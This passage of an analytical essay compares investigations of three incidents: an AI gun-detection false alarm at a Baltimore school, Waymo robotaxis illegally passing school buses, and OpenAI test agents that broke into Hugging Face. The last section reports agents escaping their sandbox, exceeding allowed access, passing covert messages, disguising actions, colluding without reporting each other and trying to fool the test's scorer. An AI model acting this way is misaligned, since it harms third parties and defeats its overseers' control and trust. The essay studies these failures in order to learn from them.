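The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, called the incident "truly unfortunate" but told reporters that "the purpose of the system is to keep all of our schools safe", according to ArcaMax. That purpose is a good standard for judging the outcome, and the system did not meet it for Allen. He told WMAR-2 News that he now sometimes stays inside after practice until his ride comes because he doesn't feel safe outside, "especially eating a bag of chips". His grandfather, Lamont Davis, said a month after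 the incident that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had detained him.

### What the inspector general examined

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints. Some alleged that the district's AI was ineffective, and others that it targeted students of colour. The office reported in November 2025.

The first statements mainly addressed whether the software raised an alert and whether people reviewed it. The inspector general also examined why the principal missed the cancellation, who received the alert and how the district had trained its staff, which are largely questions about whether the procedure was adequate.

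The report plausibly explains the principal's mistake by noting that someone who watched the video on a phone and enlarged part of the picture might not notice the text saying that staff had cancelled the alert. Matthews adds that investigators found weaknesses in school procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to police as potential active threats. Blaming the principal alone would leave the easily missed text and the weak procedures in place for the next principal.

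The findings on training make it harder to say even that the district followed its own procedure. Officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they supplied no attendance logs, so the office could not verify this. The office found that the district held only a few meetings about the alerts and gave no individual training. The in-person training may well have happened without anyone recording attendance, but the district could not show that the principal had learned what to do with an alert marked for her awareness only.

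The inspector general also concluded that the software had not mistaken a blue bag of crisps for a gun. The perceived threat came from the student's hand movement, including its position and angle, while he held an unidentified object near his hip or pocket. Matthews reports that the object's reflective properties also contributed. These details could help engineers improve the detector, but they don't change the outcome, since Allen was unarmed.

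The finding on race is less convincing. The office said Omnilert "did not show any bias", and The Baltimore Banner reported that the software considers moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But a detector designed to ignore race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if it handles dark skin poorly in evening light. To find out, investigators would need to compare false-alarm rates across groups of students, and neither the office nor the district is publicly known to have done so. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help if Allen and his teammates had been white. That question is about the principal's judgement, so investigators could not answer it by examining the software.

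The district responded that the report "affirms the information we provided" after its internal review. That is a fair description of what the inspector general found about the timeline, but not of the findings that the district couldn't document its training and that the alert's design could hide a cancellation.

### What the alert figures show

The system relies heavily on people to discard alerts, according to the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

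The students' lawsuit cites these findings as evidence that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A camera might also correctly spot a police officer's gun without anyone needing to call the police. The figure could also undercount false positives, because an alert that required a police response may still have been false. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* describes another Omnilert alert, after which officers searched nearby Parkville High School and found no weapon.

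Since the district bought the system, staff have received thousands of alerts. At that volume, even very rare mistakes add up. Suppose that 3,000 false alerts each go to 15 people, and that each person has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the cancellation and calling the police. The expected number of mistaken calls is

3,000 × 15 × 1/10,000 = 4.5.

If only five people received each alert, it would be 1.5. The inspector general recommended that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts, and this arithmetic supports the idea. But if the safety office ever cancels an alert about a real gun, a principal who sees the image and disagrees could save lives. A sensible rule might let her challenge a cancellation but make sure that she and any officer she calls know the alert was canceled.

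The published figures leave out most of what someone would need to judge whether the system makes students safer:

- how many real guns it has found, and how many it has missed;
- how often police have responded to an alert that staff had already cancelled;
- how often someone nearly sent police to a cancelled alert but noticed in time, which would be a near miss.

Without the last two, it's hard to tell whether Kenwood was a freak event or the first visible case of a common mistake.

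### Changes since the incident

The district said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations. These include reviewing the distribution list, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and training executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

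Hospitals also favour training after an incident, although it tends to be one of the weaker remedies. Training might have helped the principal, who apparently didn't know or didn't remember that she should deal with central security. It would do less for someone who knows the rule but sees what looks like a gun on a small screen. Moving to the app is more promising if it displays the cancellation over the image, so that users still see it when they zoom in.

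The strongest proposals come from the students' lawyers. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends automatically recording cancellations in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling those officers when a report began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, any of these could have corrected the principal's mistake. Checking the status would delay the response to a real gun, but probably only by seconds if the status is on the dispatcher's screen.

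The district had a protocol, which its staff used to cancel this alert within two minutes. The lawsuit therefore overstates the case in claiming that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", as quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). The lawyers argue more convincingly in their summary that gaps in how officials communicated and acted on the cancellation let the armed response go ahead. The students want damages and a court order that would stop the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training.

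The district still stood by the system in November 2026, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). A two-year state study of weapon detection in schools is unlikely to show how well the changes have worked there. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) says that all the study's published reports will omit specific information about individual schools and school systems because state law protects it.

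## Waymo cars and stopped school buses

The published figures on Baltimore County's gun alerts don't show how often police respond to cancelled alerts, but the school district in Austin, Texas, can count how often cars, including driverless ones, illegally pass its stopped buses. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in Austin and several other US cities.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and to stay stopped. Every Austin bus has cameras. A contractor uses software to pick out possible violations, and the contractor's staff discard the doubtful ones, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. School police check the rest, and the vehicle's owner gets a $300 fine.

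Jim Harris writes in School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* that Waymo cars committed 25 of these violations between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March, bringing the total to at least 26. Education Week (2026) reported in January that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, although other reports say six. Nobody is known to have been hurt, but each case counts as an incident because the car did something Waymo did not intend.

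### The fault and the fix

Waymo designs its cars not to block "priority vehicles", including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then wrongly identify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the stop arm was still out. Most of the fleet received this release in mid-September.

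- On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first event that the company later traced to this fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it near children who were getting off.
- On 17 October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation because of media coverage of the Atlanta incident. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and that other such incidents were likely.
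- On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November.
- On 20 November, the school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused.
- On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo would pause and whether it had fixed the fault. It sent a much longer list of questions on 3 December.
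- On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall, and on 10 December it filed the recall report.
- On 3 March 2026, the NTSB published preliminary findings on one of the Austin incidents.
- On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix had worked.

### Violations before and after the fix

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* places the first 19 Austin violations between 19 August and 14 November. The district wrote to Waymo in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that software updates were in place. Later reports date six more to 1, 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 and 14 January, bringing the total to 25, which matches Harris's figure.

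| Period | Stage of the remedy | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Before the fix | 14 |
| 6 to 17 November | Waymo was installing the fix | 5 |
| 18 November to 10 December | Fix in every car, recall not yet filed | 1 |
| 11 December to 10 February 2026 | Recall filed | 5 |
| 11 February to 31 March | Recall filed | At least 1 |

The dates show that five of the first 19 incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin happened while Waymo was still installing its software fix, so some of those cars may have been running the old software. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* has been summarised as saying that these five came after Waymo updated its software on 17 November.

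There were 19 violations in the 13 weeks up to 17 November, or about 1.5 a week, and six in the next 12 weeks, or about 0.5 a week. The rate fell by two-thirds, but the second period included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, when school buses hardly run. If the holidays removed three school weeks, the later rate was about 0.7 per school week, and the fall was a little over half. If the fix had done nothing, a drop at least this large would still happen by chance about 6% of the time.

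Waymo's weekly mileage in Austin may have risen. Harris reports that the company's paid rides nationwide grew from 250,000 a week in July 2025 to 400,000 a week in February 2026. If the Austin fleet also drove more miles each week, the improvement per mile was larger than the improvement per week. Neither Waymo's recall report nor the district's letter gives the miles driven in Austin.

The fix probably helped, but it did not end the problem. Waymo updated the software again in December, after collecting data on Austin's buses, and apparently once more in January. Too few violations occurred between these updates to judge each one separately.

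NHTSA's count looks worse for Waymo than Austin's. The agency said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's public count has 19 incidents before that date and at least seven after it. NHTSA's count presumably includes incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own records. The agency has kept the total confidential and lists only eight Austin citations, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

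The fix could have helped even if most of the incidents came after it, because only 13 weeks of the school year came before the fix, while the period after it could be almost a year long. If NHTSA had found 40 incidents in those 13 weeks and 60 in the next 50 weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 60%.

### What a recall requires

A recall in the United States doesn't always require a car to go back to a garage. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and fix the defect for free. The report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the remedy and the events that led to the decision. In a letter about a different recall, Alex Ansley, the head of NHTSA's recall management division, reminded Waymo that it then had to file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.

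Those progress reports count how many vehicles the manufacturer has repaired. The count is useful for defects such as faulty airbags, where the hard part is often persuading owners to bring their cars in. It is much less useful for a robotaxi company that can update its own fleet within two weeks.

Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled cars and had installed the fix in every one before it filed the recall report, so it stated that it had no owners to notify and needed no further recall schedule. But a car with the fix had already passed an Austin school bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute on 1 December, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists two more violations on 11 and 12 December, the two days after the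 filing.

Filing the recall put no new software in any car, so these later violations were failures of the November fix, though people sometimes blame the recall. Waymo says the fix had passed "successful validation" before release. The recall report does not describe the tests, so a reader can't tell whether they covered only the fault the engineers had found or school buses more generally.

### Violations the recall did not explain

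Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven are unaccounted for. Some of the difference could be due to fines that had not yet reached Waymo. But Atlanta's count starts in May, and the fault cannot have caused violations before it first appeared in a release dated 20 August.

The recall report's explanation also fits the videos poorly. Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, whereas the report describes cars that were stopped or stopping and then moved off too early. Koopman accuses Waymo of giving an incomplete account. A kinder explanation is that several faults led to the same violation and the report accurately described one of them. Waymo could then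 have fixed that fault completely while its cars kept passing stopped buses because of the others.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car met a school bus at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. The bus was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car stopped, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms.

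The software did better here than in the autumn, because the car stopped and asked a human agent when it was uncertain. The November fix could not have helped with the agent's wrong answer. The preliminary report does not establish whether the agent was careless or had a poor view of the bus. Retraining the agent would do little if the problem was a bad video feed. Waymo could also change the procedure, for instance by requiring a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. This would lengthen each doubtful stop, and a stationary car can itself be a hazard, but probably less of one than a car moving past children.

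The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It is also investigating other Austin incidents, including the one on 25 March and one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. The company says its cars have five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. It told NHTSA that none of the violations covered by the recall led to a collision. Harris also quotes a spokesperson who told Reuters that Waymo's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers".

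The crash figures deserve weight because they measure harm directly, and by July 2025 Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles, enough to provide good evidence about common types of crash. But they are the company's own figures, and Koopman points out that most of those miles involved earlier versions of the software. People could therefore credit the release that made cars worse around buses with the good record of older versions.

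The claim about school buses is harder to accept. Human drivers in Austin committed about 8,000 school bus violations in the period when Waymo cars committed 25. But Harris divides these counts by the number of vehicles, 2.1 million in greater Austin and just over 100 Waymo cars, and finds that a Waymo car was about 65 times as likely to break the law.

Harris's ratio is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends much more time on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and roughly 2,000 cars imply about 1,000 miles per car each week. If a typical private car in Austin covers 250 miles a week, the ratio falls from 65 to about 16. Koopman thinks Waymo had about 200 cars in the city, which would lower it further, to about 8. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles never go near one of the district's buses, which makes human drivers look better than they are.

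Waymo could still be right if human drivers pass stopped buses often enough when they encounter them. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus that the Waymo car passed. The fair comparison is violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's recall report mentions "increased rates" of passing buses, so the company evidently tracks something similar and could publish it.

Austin's school police have a different complaint: "The Waymos were not learning," an assistant chief, Travis Pickford, told The Texas Tribune (2026). In remarks that Koopman quotes, Pickford said that about 98% of drivers who got a ticket in the first semester did not get a second. Comparing one person with a fleet is a little unfair, since a fleet has many more chances to reoffend. But all the cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to be in the others. A ticket can change how a human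 driver behaves that afternoon, but engineers have to find and correct the cause before a robotaxi behaves differently.

### A good average and a repeated failure

Some invented numbers show how a company can have both an excellent crash record and a serious problem with school buses. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, of which 0.1 happen at stopped school buses. A robotaxi is five times safer than they are everywhere else but ten times more dangerous at school buses. Over the same distance, it has

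99.9 / 5 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 21 crashes.

If Waymo were five times safer at school buses too, it would have 20. Either way, the company can truthfully say it has about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. School buses account for so few crashes that they hardly change the average, so the average is nearly useless for finding out whether the cars stop for them.

The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each illegal pass had a one in 100 chance of hitting a child, a risk most people would consider appalling, 26 passes would still end without a collision 77% of the time (0.99²⁶).

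Koopman proposes a stricter standard, under which a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. By this standard, crashes avoided on other roads do not make up for failing to stop for a bus. He wanted Waymo to stay away from buses that were picking up or dropping off children, or put safety drivers in the cars, until it had proved it had solved the problem.

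The best argument against the pause the district demanded is that it might have caused more injuries than it prevented. The pause would have taken Waymo's cars off Austin's roads for more than eight hours a day. If the cars really are five times safer than human drivers, some passengers would have switched to a more dangerous ride. But this argument is much weaker against Koopman's narrower options, such as routing cars away from bus stops when buses are due.

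After problems that included its cars' behaviour around construction zones, Waymo limited freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to its later recall report (Waymo, 2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June 2026 and resuming freeway trips on 25 June. In Austin, it kept driving during school hours while it worked on the school bus fix. The district's police chief said Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment". A company can reasonably treat a fault at freeway speed as more urgent, but the freeway case shows that Waymo had a procedure for restricting its cars before fixing them.

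### How NHTSA is checking the fix

NHTSA asked for most of the missing information in December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of each incident, every relevant software change since March 2020, any test results, and the rules under which the software or a remote agent could decide to pass a bus. Failing to answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

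In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation called a recall query, covering 2,895 cars, to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query could lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA opened it almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix, which is a long time when the cars drive past schools every weekday.

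If NHTSA knew how many stopped buses the cars encounter, it could set a proper test. To be 95% confident that cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, it would need to see about 3,000 encounters without a violation, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The encounters would have to reflect ordinary driving, including difficult cases involving side streets, poor light or a remote agent. Waymo could stage some of them with a borrowed bus on a closed site, but a car that passes every staged test could still fail on a busy road.

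Waymo's latest evidence is better than anything it had in the winter. The company says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. Roughly 20 weeks of school passed between then and the announcement of the query in November. At the winter's rate of about 0.7 violations per school week, Austin alone would have recorded around 13 violations in that time. If Waymo's claim is complete, its cars almost certainly improved in Austin, although later updates, not the one in the recall report, may have caused the improvement. An absence of citations is much weaker evidence in places where buses have no cameras.

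*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo also wants to discuss how recall procedures should work for software that changes over time. Waymo has a point, because a replacement airbag stays in the car, but the November fix was part of a release that Waymo has since updated. NHTSA is therefore partly investigating software that may no longer be on the road. Frequent updates also make it more important to keep checking the software. Waymo says the August release triggered a fault in features that had worked until then, and another release could do the same.

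Soon after the recall query opened, Waymo issued two more recalls on 30 November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled them by hand.

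## Two investigations of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI repaired a compromised server on 5 and 6 July, but agents were misusing the rebuilt server by 8 July, much as Waymo's cars had kept passing school buses after the company fixed one fault.

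The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack flawed software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment meant to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another. Agents still got online and left each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data.

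Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published the 37-page *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* with a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

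### The signs before the attack

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to break into the package server to get online, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began replying.

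| Date | What happened | Who noticed | How they classified it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Agents attacked the server and began leaving notes | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's accounts show | Not applicable | None |
| Around 26 May | Agents used the message board and got online without permission | An unnamed internal team | Not stated | None described |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool, then on-call responders | Activity from an ExploitGym run | The run continued |
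| 4 to 5 July | The server failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | Security incident | Staff rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |

Neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers describe anyone asking, at any of these points, why the agents were behaving this way. Someone may have asked, and the team that watched the agents in May may have discussed it at length, but OpenAI doesn't say what the team concluded from its discovery or whom it told.

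The May sighting deserved attention whatever the agents' motives, because they were using the internet when OpenAI had forbidden it. It would probably count as a control incident, or at least a near-miss, under the US agencies' guidance of October 2026, though that guidance did not exist in May.

On 27 June, the responders traced the scanning to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move around the network, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

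ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent scanning a network may have looked to the responders like a normal part of the test. If hacking tests set off such alerts every day, treating one more as routine was an understandable mistake. Judging the responders fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts there were that month and what instructions they had on when to stop a run, but OpenAI published neither.

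### What OpenAI fixed in July

OpenAI's responders opened a security incident while they were restoring the server after the outage. They found the agents' administrator access, preserved the server's storage for investigation, revoked credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the server software's developer, JFrog. As a response to a break-in, this was quick and fairly thorough.

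The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI was about to run more of them. Its accounts describe no change to the agents' training or to their impossible tasks before testing resumed. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were on the internet at 00:06 the next morning, about three hours later. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

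In *What Happened*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it an "utterly insane move" to let the models continue after rebuilding the server. That is harsh if the people who approved the restart thought they were dealing with an ordinary software flaw. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI approved the restart, but neither account identifies who approved it or on what evidence. It is also unclear whether OpenAI formally closed the incident before the restart. The dates show only that a working server and a blocked flaw were enough for testing to resume.

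According to OpenAI's companion post, the leaders handling the incident did not know the message board existed, and rebuilding the server cleared it only as a side effect. WIRED quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". By contrast, Fortune's early report, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which followed a conference talk by OpenAI staff, said that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July.

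The later version is more believable because it is more detailed and less flattering. Yet on-call responders had found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the security incident. The imaginary insurer had the same problem when its complaints staff knew about the chatbot's wrong answers but the engineer did not.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its companion post that they "should have". The second wording admits that the response was inadequate, while the first could be said after almost any accident. OpenAI refers to hindsight in both sentences, so it is unclear whether it thinks its staff ought to have known better at the time.

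### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The technical report treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

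While following up this alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, they would not have triggered that alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack, since its investigators had come across the name of OpenAI's package server. Google's sample postmortem has a section on where the team got lucky, and the alert would belong there.

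### What the outside reviewers could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. They could not run the model behind most of the attack, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

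OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions covering the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. They excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and planned remedies, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

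Under these terms, the outside reviewers could not assess the decisions that OpenAI's staff made in May, June and July. Checking the company's report was not part of their job, and they did not see it before publication. Their review is therefore not independent confirmation of OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues write that they marked every redaction that was important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model.

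The reviewers had far too much evidence to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants made errors and tended to view the agents they were studying charitably. The reviewers could not rule out deliberate deception. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". The reviewers also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, although every case they caught was a small and obvious test.

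The review found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. Basu adds that only a handful considered telling OpenAI and none did, which is a reason to worry about expecting agents to report each other.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Both investigations attribute the incident partly to tasks that the agents could not solve. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board.

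OpenAI's report also examines training, which the outside reviewers could not do. It describes agents "reward hacking", or finding unintended ways to get a high score. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it, and the training system rewarded the copy. OpenAI later found that this kind of cheating had become more common during training that contributed to the main model. An engineer who had asked in May why agents kept probing the package server might have found the same trend, though OpenAI had newer methods and hindsight.

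The investigations differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke in to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the main message board, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's companion post also includes this explanation, so the company evidently accepts at least part of it.

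The right remedy depends on the agent's motive. Hiding the answers more carefully could stop an agent that wants them, but it does nothing about one that already has them and wants to look honest.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Such a scorer gives full marks to a correct answer obtained by cheating, which is a reason not to judge by results alone.

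ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, yet only 22% of its tasks had never been passed by an OpenAI model. If that estimate is right, models had probably already passed some of the impossible tasks in unintended ways, and OpenAI had counted these as successes. The company now says it is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

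### Which of the three questions each investigation answers

| Question | OpenAI's report and post | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Answered for the agents, which broke their limits. Unanswered for staff | Answered for the agents. Staff were outside the scope |
| Adequacy | Partly. OpenAI admits to weak isolation, missing monitoring and poor escalation, but gives little detail on what staff knew | Only for the test, whose impossible tasks contributed. Safeguards were outside the scope |
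| Outcome | Mostly. OpenAI describes the damage and calls the incident unacceptable in substance | Partly. The review covers the agents' actions up to 13 July, but not the full extent of the damage |

OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and, unlike Boeing, did not defend itself by saying that it had followed procedure. Its technical report follows the agents almost minute by minute at times, but doesn't make clear whether any employee broke a rule. There may have been no rule to break. OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developers' intentions) to its existing incident plan, which suggests that the plan lacked an adequate one.

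Other gaps are smaller. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside review partly fills this gap, as it found that the instructions clearly told agents to use only one intended method. WIRED points out that OpenAI did not explain why the alert came only on 5 July when the server had failed on 4 July.

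### The missing reasoning of employees

Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by the models, "nor any OpenAI employee reasoning either". The complaint about the models is a little unfair to OpenAI as a whole, because its companion post quotes the agents repeatedly, but neither document includes employees' reasoning. In a follow-up post on the METR and Redwood review, he says OpenAI's report lacked self-reflection, especially about decision-making and safety culture.

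The omission matters most for the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. If the responders thought the agents were safely contained, OpenAI needed to give them better information about the network. If they thought scanning was normal in a hacking test, they needed a clearer idea of what abnormal behaviour looks like. Or they may have been worried but unsure whether they could halt another team's expensive experiment, in which case better monitoring would not have helped much. OpenAI may know which of these is true, but outsiders don't, so they can't tell whether its remedies address the mistake.

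A blameless postmortem can include what a responder believed without naming the responder. OpenAI could have written, for example, that a responder believed the agents had no route to the internet. OpenAI's report blames nobody, but it lacks the candid explanations that a blameless review is supposed to produce.

Legal risk may help explain why OpenAI said little about what its employees were thinking. According to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena that week. OpenAI's outside counsel also took part in the response to the incident. Any statement about an employee's thinking could end up in court, so caution would be understandable. OpenAI also wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so its August report was not meant to be its final account.

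### Whether OpenAI's candour set a useful precedent

Critics know about the internal team's sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the training that rewarded cheating largely because OpenAI disclosed them. OpenAI could have left out these failures, and outsiders would have struggled to discover them. If every admission brings only more criticism, the next company to have such an incident may admit less.

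OpenAI was also unusually open with the outside reviewers. It agreed to the review eight days after announcing its role in the incident, and let the reviewers return twice when they found gaps in the data. Wijk and colleagues call the review an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They have some interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, whose permission they would need for another review, but the access to raw reasoning supports their praise. Without that access, they might not have learned why the agents wanted to study the scorer.

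One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to calling the review independent when OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the reviewers again. The commenter wanted reviewers to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has. Another commenter thought the review was limited but still much better than having only the company's account.

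OpenAI set a useful precedent by showing that a company can give outsiders its agents' private reasoning within weeks. The precedent is weaker in another respect, because OpenAI did not let outsiders examine its managers' decisions. Another company could copy that arrangement and advertise it as a full independent investigation. The NTSB also relies on companies for technical help, but those companies do not choose the questions it investigates.

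The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. That access would help explain why agents misbehave, but investigators would still need staff messages and interviews to explain why people let the agents continue.

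### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI says it quickly blocked ExploitGym, removed the package server from the affected research environment and stopped all use of the main model by 25 July. It says it also paused some training, and Sabin reports that it delayed the release of its Astra model. The delay is better evidence than a promise because it was costly and visible from outside. OpenAI's later alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra also fit its plan to test models before staff rely on them.

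The planned changes to incident response are harder to check. OpenAI wants to centralise a process in which alignment, safety and security staff could each see part of a problem. The new protocol is meant to:

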